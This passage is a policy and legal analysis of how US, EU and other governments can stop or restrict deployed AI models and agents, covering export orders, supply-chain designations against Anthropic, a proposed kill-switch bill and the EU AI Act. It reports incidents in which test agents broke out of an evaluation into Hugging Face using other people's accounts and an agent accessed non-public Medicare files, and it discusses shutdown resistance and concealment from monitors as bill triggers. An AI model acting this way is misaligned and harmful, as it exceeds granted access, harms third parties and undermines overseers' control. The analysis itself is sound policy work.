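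On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Lutnick told Anthropic that it "no longer required" a licence, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That left Legion with no order to vacate, and a court would normally dismiss such a case as moot. Legion's best answer is that a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that it won't start again. Kessler has since strengthened that argument by telling Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

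Future challenges will also be difficult because 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge a federal agency for acting arbitrarily or without proper procedure. Courts can still hear claims that an official exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but these are harder to win, so a poorly justified letter can stay in force long enough to achieve its purpose.

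### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the President to declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings with foreign persons. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control usually does this by adding names to a sanctions list. This is very precise against a known foreign target, because every US provider has to cut off a listed hacking group while other customers keep their access. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Harvard essay's doubts about what counts as a "release" matter less here.

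These powers do not reach an American fraud ring or a foreign one that nobody has identified. A listed group can also sign up under another name, and the provider then has to work out who is behind the account.

The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), further limits IEEPA by barring the government from using it to regulate trade in "informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly on this ground. Legion has argued that a model's outputs are informational materials too. This seems plausible for a chatbot that answers questions about history, but less so for an agent that logs in to a supplier's website and places orders, because that work looks more like a service. If courts made this distinction, the government could restrict agents under IEEPA more easily than chatbots.

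The Harvard essay also considers Executive Order 13873, which relies on IEEPA to protect American communications technology from foreign adversaries. That order was designed for imports, so the essay finds it a poor basis for the June order. It would better fit the reverse case, in which a company in China supplies a model to users in the United States.

### Consumer protection, recalls, directives and state laws

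The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has probably come closest to ending a single AI deployment by order. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order applied only to Rite Aid, the deployer in the terms of the furniture maker's example, and not to the software's provider, so other companies could go on using the same kind of software. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the order came too late to prevent any of the harm. In urgent cases the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction, but it would still have to show deception or a likely injury to consumers. That would be difficult if an agent were buying restricted solvent from a willing supplier.

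Recall powers work faster but cover only certain products. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. California had already suspended its driverless permits. The Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and it must offer a hearing within ten days. A recall applies to a version of a product, so it can't single out one user. A purchasing agent is neither a vehicle nor a medical device, and it has no comparable regulator.

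The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can direct civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product. It did so in December 2020, within a day of the discovery that spies had compromised SolarWinds network software. It could do the same to an AI agent on agency networks, but it has no such power over private companies. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that CISA develop federal standards for agent identifiers, including how to revoke them. A directive could then name a single agent, instead of a whole product as it would have to today.

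State frontier-AI laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Neither law creates a procedure for ordering the shutdown of a particular deployment.

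### The two designations of Anthropic

Supply-chain law lets the government remove a supplier from its own systems without affecting anyone else's. In early 2026 the administration used two such statutes against Anthropic and claimed powers that neither grants.

The dispute was about contract terms. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal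 agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour after the order, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier only from such systems. He must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. This is the only power in the table that requires an official to look for a narrower option before acting.

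Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that Hegseth had not done so in any meaningful way (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that he had recited the statutory phrase with no sign of analysis behind it. His six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none discussed an alternative. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all business with the company.

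Lin's ruling also shows how much an official can misunderstand about who controls a deployment. The only risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't do this. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the department and its contractors test and run, and it can neither see the department's prompts nor shut the model down. Ordering Anthropic to stop a deployment inside the department would have achieved nothing, because only the department and its contractors could stop it. Lin found that Anthropic could readily have corrected the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the memo beforehand, and that the failure to show it the memo violated its right to due process. She also found that the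 government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Hegseth's second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. He had made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. 4713, which sends challenges directly to that court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that FASCSA adds the words "or otherwise manipulate" to its list of risks, and that the majority read them as requiring no malice. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained its restrictions into the model, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds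 Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The two courts disagreed about urgency and motive as well as the wording of two statutes. Lin saw no emergency that excused the lack of notice, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent because war with Iran began within days. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks. Lin had the better evidence on motive. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract, which he would be unlikely to write to a company he suspected of sabotage.

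The FASCSA designation remains in force for defence contractors, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and by mid-November Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, the government can exclude a domestic AI supplier for openly building limits into its product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not believe Congress had intended to allow this.

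### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a US House bill that Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create the first US power designed to stop AI systems. It would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It would bind companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would revise these definitions each year.

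The thresholds limit the bill to a handful of providers. It would not cover the furniture maker or a group that publishes model weights without earning much from them. It also would not cover a start-up in the year of its first successful model, however dangerous that model was.

The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend access for a particular "account, user, or use pattern". The last of these would allow the most precise action. A use pattern might be repeated orders for a restricted solvent by agents on any account. A provider could act on that pattern without knowing anyone's name or nationality, though this would also block legitimate buyers. The bill does not mention individual agents or their credentials, so if several agents share an account and behave alike, the provider might still have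 to stop them all.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text has four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
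- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers are badly matched, because unintended conduct counts only if it does enormous harm, while an unintended goal counts even if it does none. If an outsider hid an instruction in a web page and the furniture maker's agent followed it and bought the wrong glue, the agent would be pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. Read literally, the definition would make this a loss-of-control scenario. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

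None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and the Fable 5 episode (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but it may not cover either.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion occurred "during an internal evaluation" in which it prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, Roll Call reported. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole episode. The exclusion for testing makes sense for harmless experiments, since a laboratory shouldn't have to fear an order for provoking a model into resisting shutdown. It would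 work better if it stopped applying as soon as a system affected anyone outside the test.

The Fable 5 bypass is an easier case, because nobody has shown that it caused deaths, large losses or a loss of control. The bill requires providers to be able to suspend users who pose a risk, and it mentions "credible risk" when it describes graduated measures, but the emergency power applies only after a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have ordered anything. Under the bill, officials would still have had only export controls for the kind of danger that worried them in June.

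Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, after which the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

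A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about fifteen times the average daily revenue of a company with just $500 million in annual revenue. The bill has no penalty for stopping too much, and its proportionality requirement binds the Secretary, not the company. An uncertain provider would therefore still have the same incentive Anthropic had in June to shut down more than the order requires.

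### Selective use and the case for secrecy

The more precisely an official can target a deployment, the more it matters how he chooses, because he can use the same power to single out one company. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Hegseth, who had designated Anthropic in the winter, publicly celebrated the export order in June. Outsiders could not rule out that politics motivated Lutnick, because he published no standard for comparing Anthropic's model with its rivals'. But this does not prove a political motive, and Amazon's report gave him a reason unrelated to the earlier quarrel. Just Security argued that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same flaw.

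Suspicion of this kind could delay warnings about dangerous models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a developer who finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that acts unpredictably. The government would then have less time to prepare a narrow response. They also warn that under an arbitrary process, a company's fate may depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety.

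Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 did little to settle this. It created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler cited BIS's power to limit models' distribution. If officials can threaten companies with a private letter, they have less need of a statute, and companies have less reason to regard the framework as voluntary.

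Days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company had an interest in those protections, but Rozenshtein, who has no such stake, also called for meaningful standards and a defined process.

The case for acting quickly and in private is still serious. If officials announce that a model has a flaw and then hold hearings, attackers can exploit it in the meantime, and publishing the evidence may teach them how. Courts accept the same reasoning when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money, because advance notice would let the group move it. Military users have a further argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer's statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that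 reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations where the department cannot tolerate it.

These arguments justify keeping a flaw from the public and postponing a hearing, but not keeping the reasons from the company, which already has the model and is usually the only party able to repair it. Lin drew on earlier rulings about terrorist groups and Chinese military companies, in which judges required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Even where that need exists, officials can send their reasons with the order or a day later. Anthropic said that in June it had received only verbal evidence.

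H.R. 9917 would improve on the June procedure but would not fully meet this standard. The Secretary would have to report the determination behind each order to Congress, but the bill does not require written reasons for the company, which would have only 48 hours to contest the order. The bill also gives only the provider a right to appeal. A customer in Legion's position, cut off through no fault of its own, would have no way to ask for an exemption.

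## What can the European Union and other governments order?

The European Union has a general AI statute, which the US Congress has not agreed on. Under the AI Act, in force since August 2024, officials can order a company to correct an AI system, stop selling it or disable it for existing users. They normally have to state their reasons and hear the company first. But the Act is a product-safety law, so most of its powers apply to a product and the company that supplies it, and officials can direct them at a single customer's use only in some cases. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act to redistribute these powers and postpone many of the duties they would enforce.

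### Who supervises models and who supervises systems

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The language model behind the furniture maker's purchasing agent is a general-purpose model, and the agent itself is an AI system. Agents have no legal category of their own. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" as an example under a catch-all code for emerging technologies. Certification bodies use such codes to state what they are competent to assess.

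This division decides who may act:

- The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office.
- National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products are safe and lawful, supervise most AI systems.
- The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

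The earlier wording of the *EU AI Act* let the AI Office supervise AI systems whose provider had also made the model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where the system and the model come from the same corporate group. The exceptions include AI in medical devices and other regulated products, AI in critical infrastructure, and certain systems for police, border control, finance and the courts.

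Different authorities can therefore supervise two agents that behave identically. If a model provider sells its own purchasing agent, the AI Office supervises the provider. If a software company sells an agent built on the same model, a national authority supervises that company. National authorities supervise the customers in both cases, unless the customers belong to the model provider's corporate group. A national authority that wants action on the model provider's agent has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

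### Stopping a system that presents a risk

National authorities' main power is in Article 79. The Commission runs a website that publishes the law article by article, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* sets out these steps:

1. An authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It checks the system against all the requirements of the Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, it also involves the bodies that protect them, such as equality authorities.
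2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the "relevant operator" to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter limit.
3. The operator must make the correction in every system concerned that it has supplied in the Union. If the problem crosses borders, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
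4. If the operator fails to act in time, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
5. Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must see to it that their own markets are covered too.

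Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall gets it back from existing customers or disables it. A withdrawal would not stop an agent that is already running, so an authority that wants to stop it has to order a recall.

The procedure can take longer than 15 days, because the 15-day limit applies only once the authority has found a breach, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance also gives the operator at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order, unless the matter is too urgent, and requires the authority to state its exact grounds.

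An authority can address an order to the company that uses a system as well as to the one that sells it because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out, the Act counts deployers as operators. If one company has set up its agent badly, the authority can therefore order only that company to correct it, without taking the product off sale. The authority has less leverage if the company refuses, because the measures in step 4 mostly concern supplying a system or putting it into service, so they are easier to apply to sellers than to users.

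Article 79 also leaves a gap for agents, because an order requires a breach of the Act, and most of the Act's requirements apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk, which do not include buying supplies. If the furniture maker's agent buys a restricted solvent, the agent may well comply with the few rules in the Act that apply to it. Authorities can act against some dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 82* limits this power to high-risk systems. The solvent purchases would be a matter for chemicals law or the police.

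### The AI Office's own procedure

The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, along with a procedure that the Omnibus added in Articles 75a to 75d. It can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to explain its system or preserve data. If it suspects a breach, it can open an investigation. It then sends the company preliminary findings and the measures it is considering, before adopting a decision that gives the company a reasonable period to comply. The company can end the case sooner by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding.

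This is likely to take months. In an emergency, the AI Office could instead use the general power of market surveillance authorities to have a product restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Omnibus gives the AI Office that power, and a recital confirms that the office may rely on it. The office has to notify the national authority before restricting a system on that country's market.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines:

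- €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices;
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by operators;
- €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information.

The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. The AI Office can also impose penalties on a company of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. A company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so it could owe up to €500,000 a day.

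As in the United States, nobody fines a company for shutting down more than it needs to. But a company that has read preliminary findings knows what it has to change, so it has less reason than Anthropic had in June to switch everything off to be safe.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Only the Commission can act against a general-purpose model itself. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lists three things it can request from a provider:

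- compliance with the duties of model providers, such as documentation;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Although this power is called a "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, including through direct access. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, who can offer commitments. Article 93 sets no time limits, so the Commission can set its own pace.

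Article 93 sets a stricter condition for mitigation than for withdrawal, the most drastic measure. The Commission can request mitigation only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union, while withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality still binds the Commission, so a withdrawal would be hard to defend if mitigation would be enough.

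Mitigation would have suited the June dispute well if Anthropic's account of it is right, because the Commission could have requested a repair to Fable 5's safeguards without mentioning anyone's nationality. However, the Commission's power to request one did not apply until August. Withdrawal would stop every system in the Union that depends on the model. The Commission might also request a restriction that closes the model to one group of customers, but this could raise the same identification problem as the June order.

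### Duties that could support a narrow order

For high-risk systems, the Act requires some of the controls and evidence needed to intervene precisely. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the Act does not prescribe their exact contents. An investigator might therefore learn that an agent rejected an applicant at 10:14 but not who had allowed it to reject anyone.

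Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to use that control. This gives deployers, who are closest to the system's use, a working way to stop it. However, Article 14 doesn't require a separate control for each running instance, so if a company runs twelve copies of an agent, one button that stops all twelve would probably comply.

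Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system, without waiting for an order, if the deployer has reason to think that using it according to its instructions may present a risk. The deployer must then inform the supplier and the authority. Suspension by one deployer affects nobody else, so its purity is close to 100%, but the deployer has to notice the problem and be willing to give up a tool it uses.

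The supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system built on it must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. The two companies could use the agreement to ensure that the supplier can cut off one system without affecting its other customers, although the Act does not require this.

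### What the EU database records

Providers must register themselves and their Annex III systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*. This applies even if a provider considers its system not to be high-risk. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 71*, the Commission controls the EU database, and most entries are public and should be machine-readable.

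The registration fields in the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VIII* would answer only some of the questions an authority has when it wants to stop one agent:

| Question | What the database records |
|---|---|
| Who supplies the system? | Name, address and contact details of the provider |
| What is it for? | Its intended purpose and, for high-risk systems, a short description of its inputs and logic |
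| Is it still on sale? | Whether it is on the market or in service, discontinued or recalled |
| Where is it available? | Member states, for high-risk systems only |
| Which model does it run on? | No dedicated field |
| Who uses it? | Public bodies and those acting for them |
| Which copies are running? | Nothing |
| What may a particular agent do, for whom and until when? | Nothing |

The entry for a system includes its trade name and a reference that makes it traceable. Like a washing machine's model number, these identify the product but not each unit in use. An authority could find the seller of a recruitment agent in minutes, but it would then have to ask the seller for a list of customers, and each customer for a list of its running agents.

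The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that private companies need not register their use of a system. The database leaves out almost every private deployment and all systems outside Annex III, so its front page, the Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, overstates its coverage by promising "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

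The Omnibus also removed two fields for systems that their providers consider not high-risk. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for thinking so or list the countries where the system is available. They still have to name the legal condition they rely on, but an authority that doubts a claim now has less information with which to check it.

### What applies now

The powers now start before the requirements for high-risk systems. The AI Office's exclusive competence and new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and so have Article 79 and the Commission's powers over models. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to start that day, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an authority can open a case about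 a recruitment agent but can't fault it for lacking logs or a stop button.

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter's section on registration. But a provider has to register a system because it is high-risk, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The database will therefore probably have few entries until December 2027.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a recruitment agent on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same agent. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption's importance depends on whether moving an agent to a newer model counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents will lose the exemption quickly, because companies replace models often.

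The best-known European order against an AI service was made under data-protection law. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The order applied to people based on their location rather than their nationality, so OpenAI could comply by blocking access from Italy.

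Enforcement under the new powers will be easier to follow than the June letters were, because the AI Office has to publish its non-compliance decisions and binding commitments, with the names of the companies and any penalties.

### A recruitment agent with three companies behind it

Suppose a French company makes a general-purpose model. A German software company builds a recruitment agent on it and starts selling the agent to employers in January 2028. The German company soon has 400 customers in the Union, 60 of them in Spain. One of the Spanish customers is a hotel chain, whose agent reads applications, ranks the candidates, invites some to interviews and rejects the rest. Applicants complain to the Spanish authority that the chain's agent rejects nearly everyone over fifty.

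The French and German companies are unrelated, so the AI Office does not supervise the agent. What the Spanish authority can do depends on where the fault lies:

| Cause | Available order | Others affected |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel chain told the agent to prefer "digital natives" | The Spanish authority orders the chain to correct the instruction or stop using the agent | None |
| The German company's ranking method marks down long careers | The Spanish authority orders the German company to correct, withdraw or recall the agent | The other 59 Spanish customers, then the 340 elsewhere |
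| The French company's model is biased against older people | The Commission requests mitigation or a restriction from the French company | Potentially every system in the Union built on the model |

If the hotel chain's instruction caused the agent to reject older applicants, the target is one deployment. A recall throughout Spain would stop 60 deployments to reach that one, a purity of 1.7%. If the ranking method was the cause, all 400 deployments are targets. The Spanish recall would have 100% purity but only 15% coverage, because the agent would keep rejecting older applicants in other countries until the German company corrected it there or other authorities acted. The Spanish authority may also need help from its German counterpart to enforce an order against a company outside Spain.

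To choose correctly, the authority has to know what the hotel chain told the agent to do. The logs would show the rejections but might not contain the instruction. The authority can demand documents from the chain and the German company, and the chain has a duty to cooperate. This would work for a discrimination complaint, where a few weeks' delay does limited damage, but it would be too slow for an agent that was breaking into computers.

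If the French company had built the agent itself, the AI Office would deal with the product instead of the Spanish authority. The Spanish authority would still supervise the hotel chain and could correct the chain's instruction, but it would have to ask the AI Office to act on a fault in the ranking method and might wait four months for an answer.

The hotel chain could also have used a general office agent to handle applications. Because this changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, Article 25 would make the chain the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original supplier would have to share documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Such a clause is easy to add to a contract, so many suppliers presumably will add one. The company legally responsible for the agent would then be unable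 to explain to the authority how it works.

Before December 2027, the Spanish data-protection authority would be better placed to act than the AI Act authority. The General Data Protection Regulation lets it ban the hotel chain from using the agent on applicants' data if the processing is unlawful. Such a ban would not affect the German company's other customers. This may be the most precise power that European officials have over a deployed agent, but it covers only the processing of personal data, so it would not help against the furniture maker's solvent orders.

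### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its strongest blocking powers are in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content. If a website breaks its duties under the Act, sections 144 to 147 let the communications regulator Ofcom ask a court to make payment and advertising companies stop serving it, or to make internet providers and app stores block it. The Act might cover an AI chatbot that searches the web, but it would not cover a company's recruitment agent.

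British data-protection law is more useful for acting against a single deployment. Section 149 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner order an organisation to stop using personal data in a particular way. In February 2024 the Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Other customers of the same suppliers could keep using the technology, as other shops could after the American order against Rite Aid.

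China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers a customer using its service illegally to act against that customer, for example by limiting functions or by suspending or ending the service (Article 14). The provider must also keep records and report the matter. Article 21 lets officials suspend a provider's service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. For services from abroad, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking them. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify their users' real identities. A Chinese provider should therefore find it easier than Anthropic did to work out whose account to suspend.

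The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that only use generative AI internally, so a hotel chain's own recruitment agent would probably fall outside them. Officials could still use China's data-protection and cybersecurity laws.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the European model. It counts hiring among the "high-impact" uses of AI. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it. The Act imposes duties on companies that develop AI or supply products and services that use it. The minister could therefore give an order to the German software company if it sold its agent in Korea, but probably not to a hotel chain that used the agent. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and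 the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

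## Can authorities find an agent and trace it to whoever runs it?

The Spanish authority in the recruitment example could start with the hotel chain's name, because the rejected applicants knew where they had applied. An agent that acts over the internet often leaves no such name. Before an authority can order anyone to stop it, somebody has to notice that an agent is at work, tell it apart from other agents and from people, and link it to a person or organisation that can receive the order. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. In July 2026 Hugging Face noticed within days that agents had broken into its systems, but it couldn't tell whose they were. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into one of its websites in June, and learned of the breach from OpenAI almost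 three months later.

### What a service can see

When the furniture maker's agent visits the screw supplier's website, the supplier's server records a network address, the time, the pages requested and a line of text that the visiting software sends to identify itself. The address shows which company connects the machine to the internet. If the agent runs on a rented server, this is usually a cloud company, which knows who pays for the server but may not know what runs on it. The payer could be the furniture maker, a bookkeeping firm that runs agents for forty workshops, or a software company that sells agents to both. The line of text is even weaker evidence, because whoever writes the program chooses it. An agent that operates an ordinary browser can send the same line as a person using that browser.

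A login or access key identifies a customer if nobody else uses it. OpenAI's agents reached other Australian government sites besides Medicare's. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports the company's statement about them, which includes two cases where credentials would not have reliably identified the user. The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers, so those credentials show only that somebody used the tool. At Victoria's health department, agents used an access key they had found exposed, so a log of its use would point first to the key's rightful holder.

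Traffic can also pass through intermediaries. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents used four other people's accounts on four outside services, according to OpenAI (2026). They used one to relay outgoing traffic and another for storage. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an agent worked through someone else's application on Modal, a cloud company. An investigator who followed that traffic back from Hugging Face would have reached Modal, and then a Modal customer who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. Suspending that customer would have closed one route but left the agents running.

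Even that application's name was misleading. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recounts that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers, whose hacking test OpenAI was running, had played no part in OpenAI's deployment. An unknown third party had set up the outside application and named it after a different test, CyberGym.

Telling agents apart is hard even for the company that runs them if they share credentials. OpenAI had given many of its test agents one shared credential for an internal store of software packages, so it could not tell from the credential alone which agent had done what. It removed the shared credential from new tests in early July, after agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI later used records of its test runs to work out which of two models was behind particular actions. Hugging Face saw only the activity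 that reached its systems, more than 17,000 recorded events from what its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (temporary computing environments).

### The Medicare portal: 83 days until the first warning

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of Medicare's statistics portal while looking for them. Nearly every later step can be dated from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

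| Date in 2026, Australian time | Step | Time since the previous step | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files | – | Nobody raises an alarm |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 54 days | OpenAI's review of old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Security staff see the email | 1.5 days | OpenAI's email |
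| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 4 days | Services Australia's own tests |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 4 days | The responsible minister's team |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 5 days | The government |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June. The two dates agree, because 4 am on 19 June in Canberra was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco.

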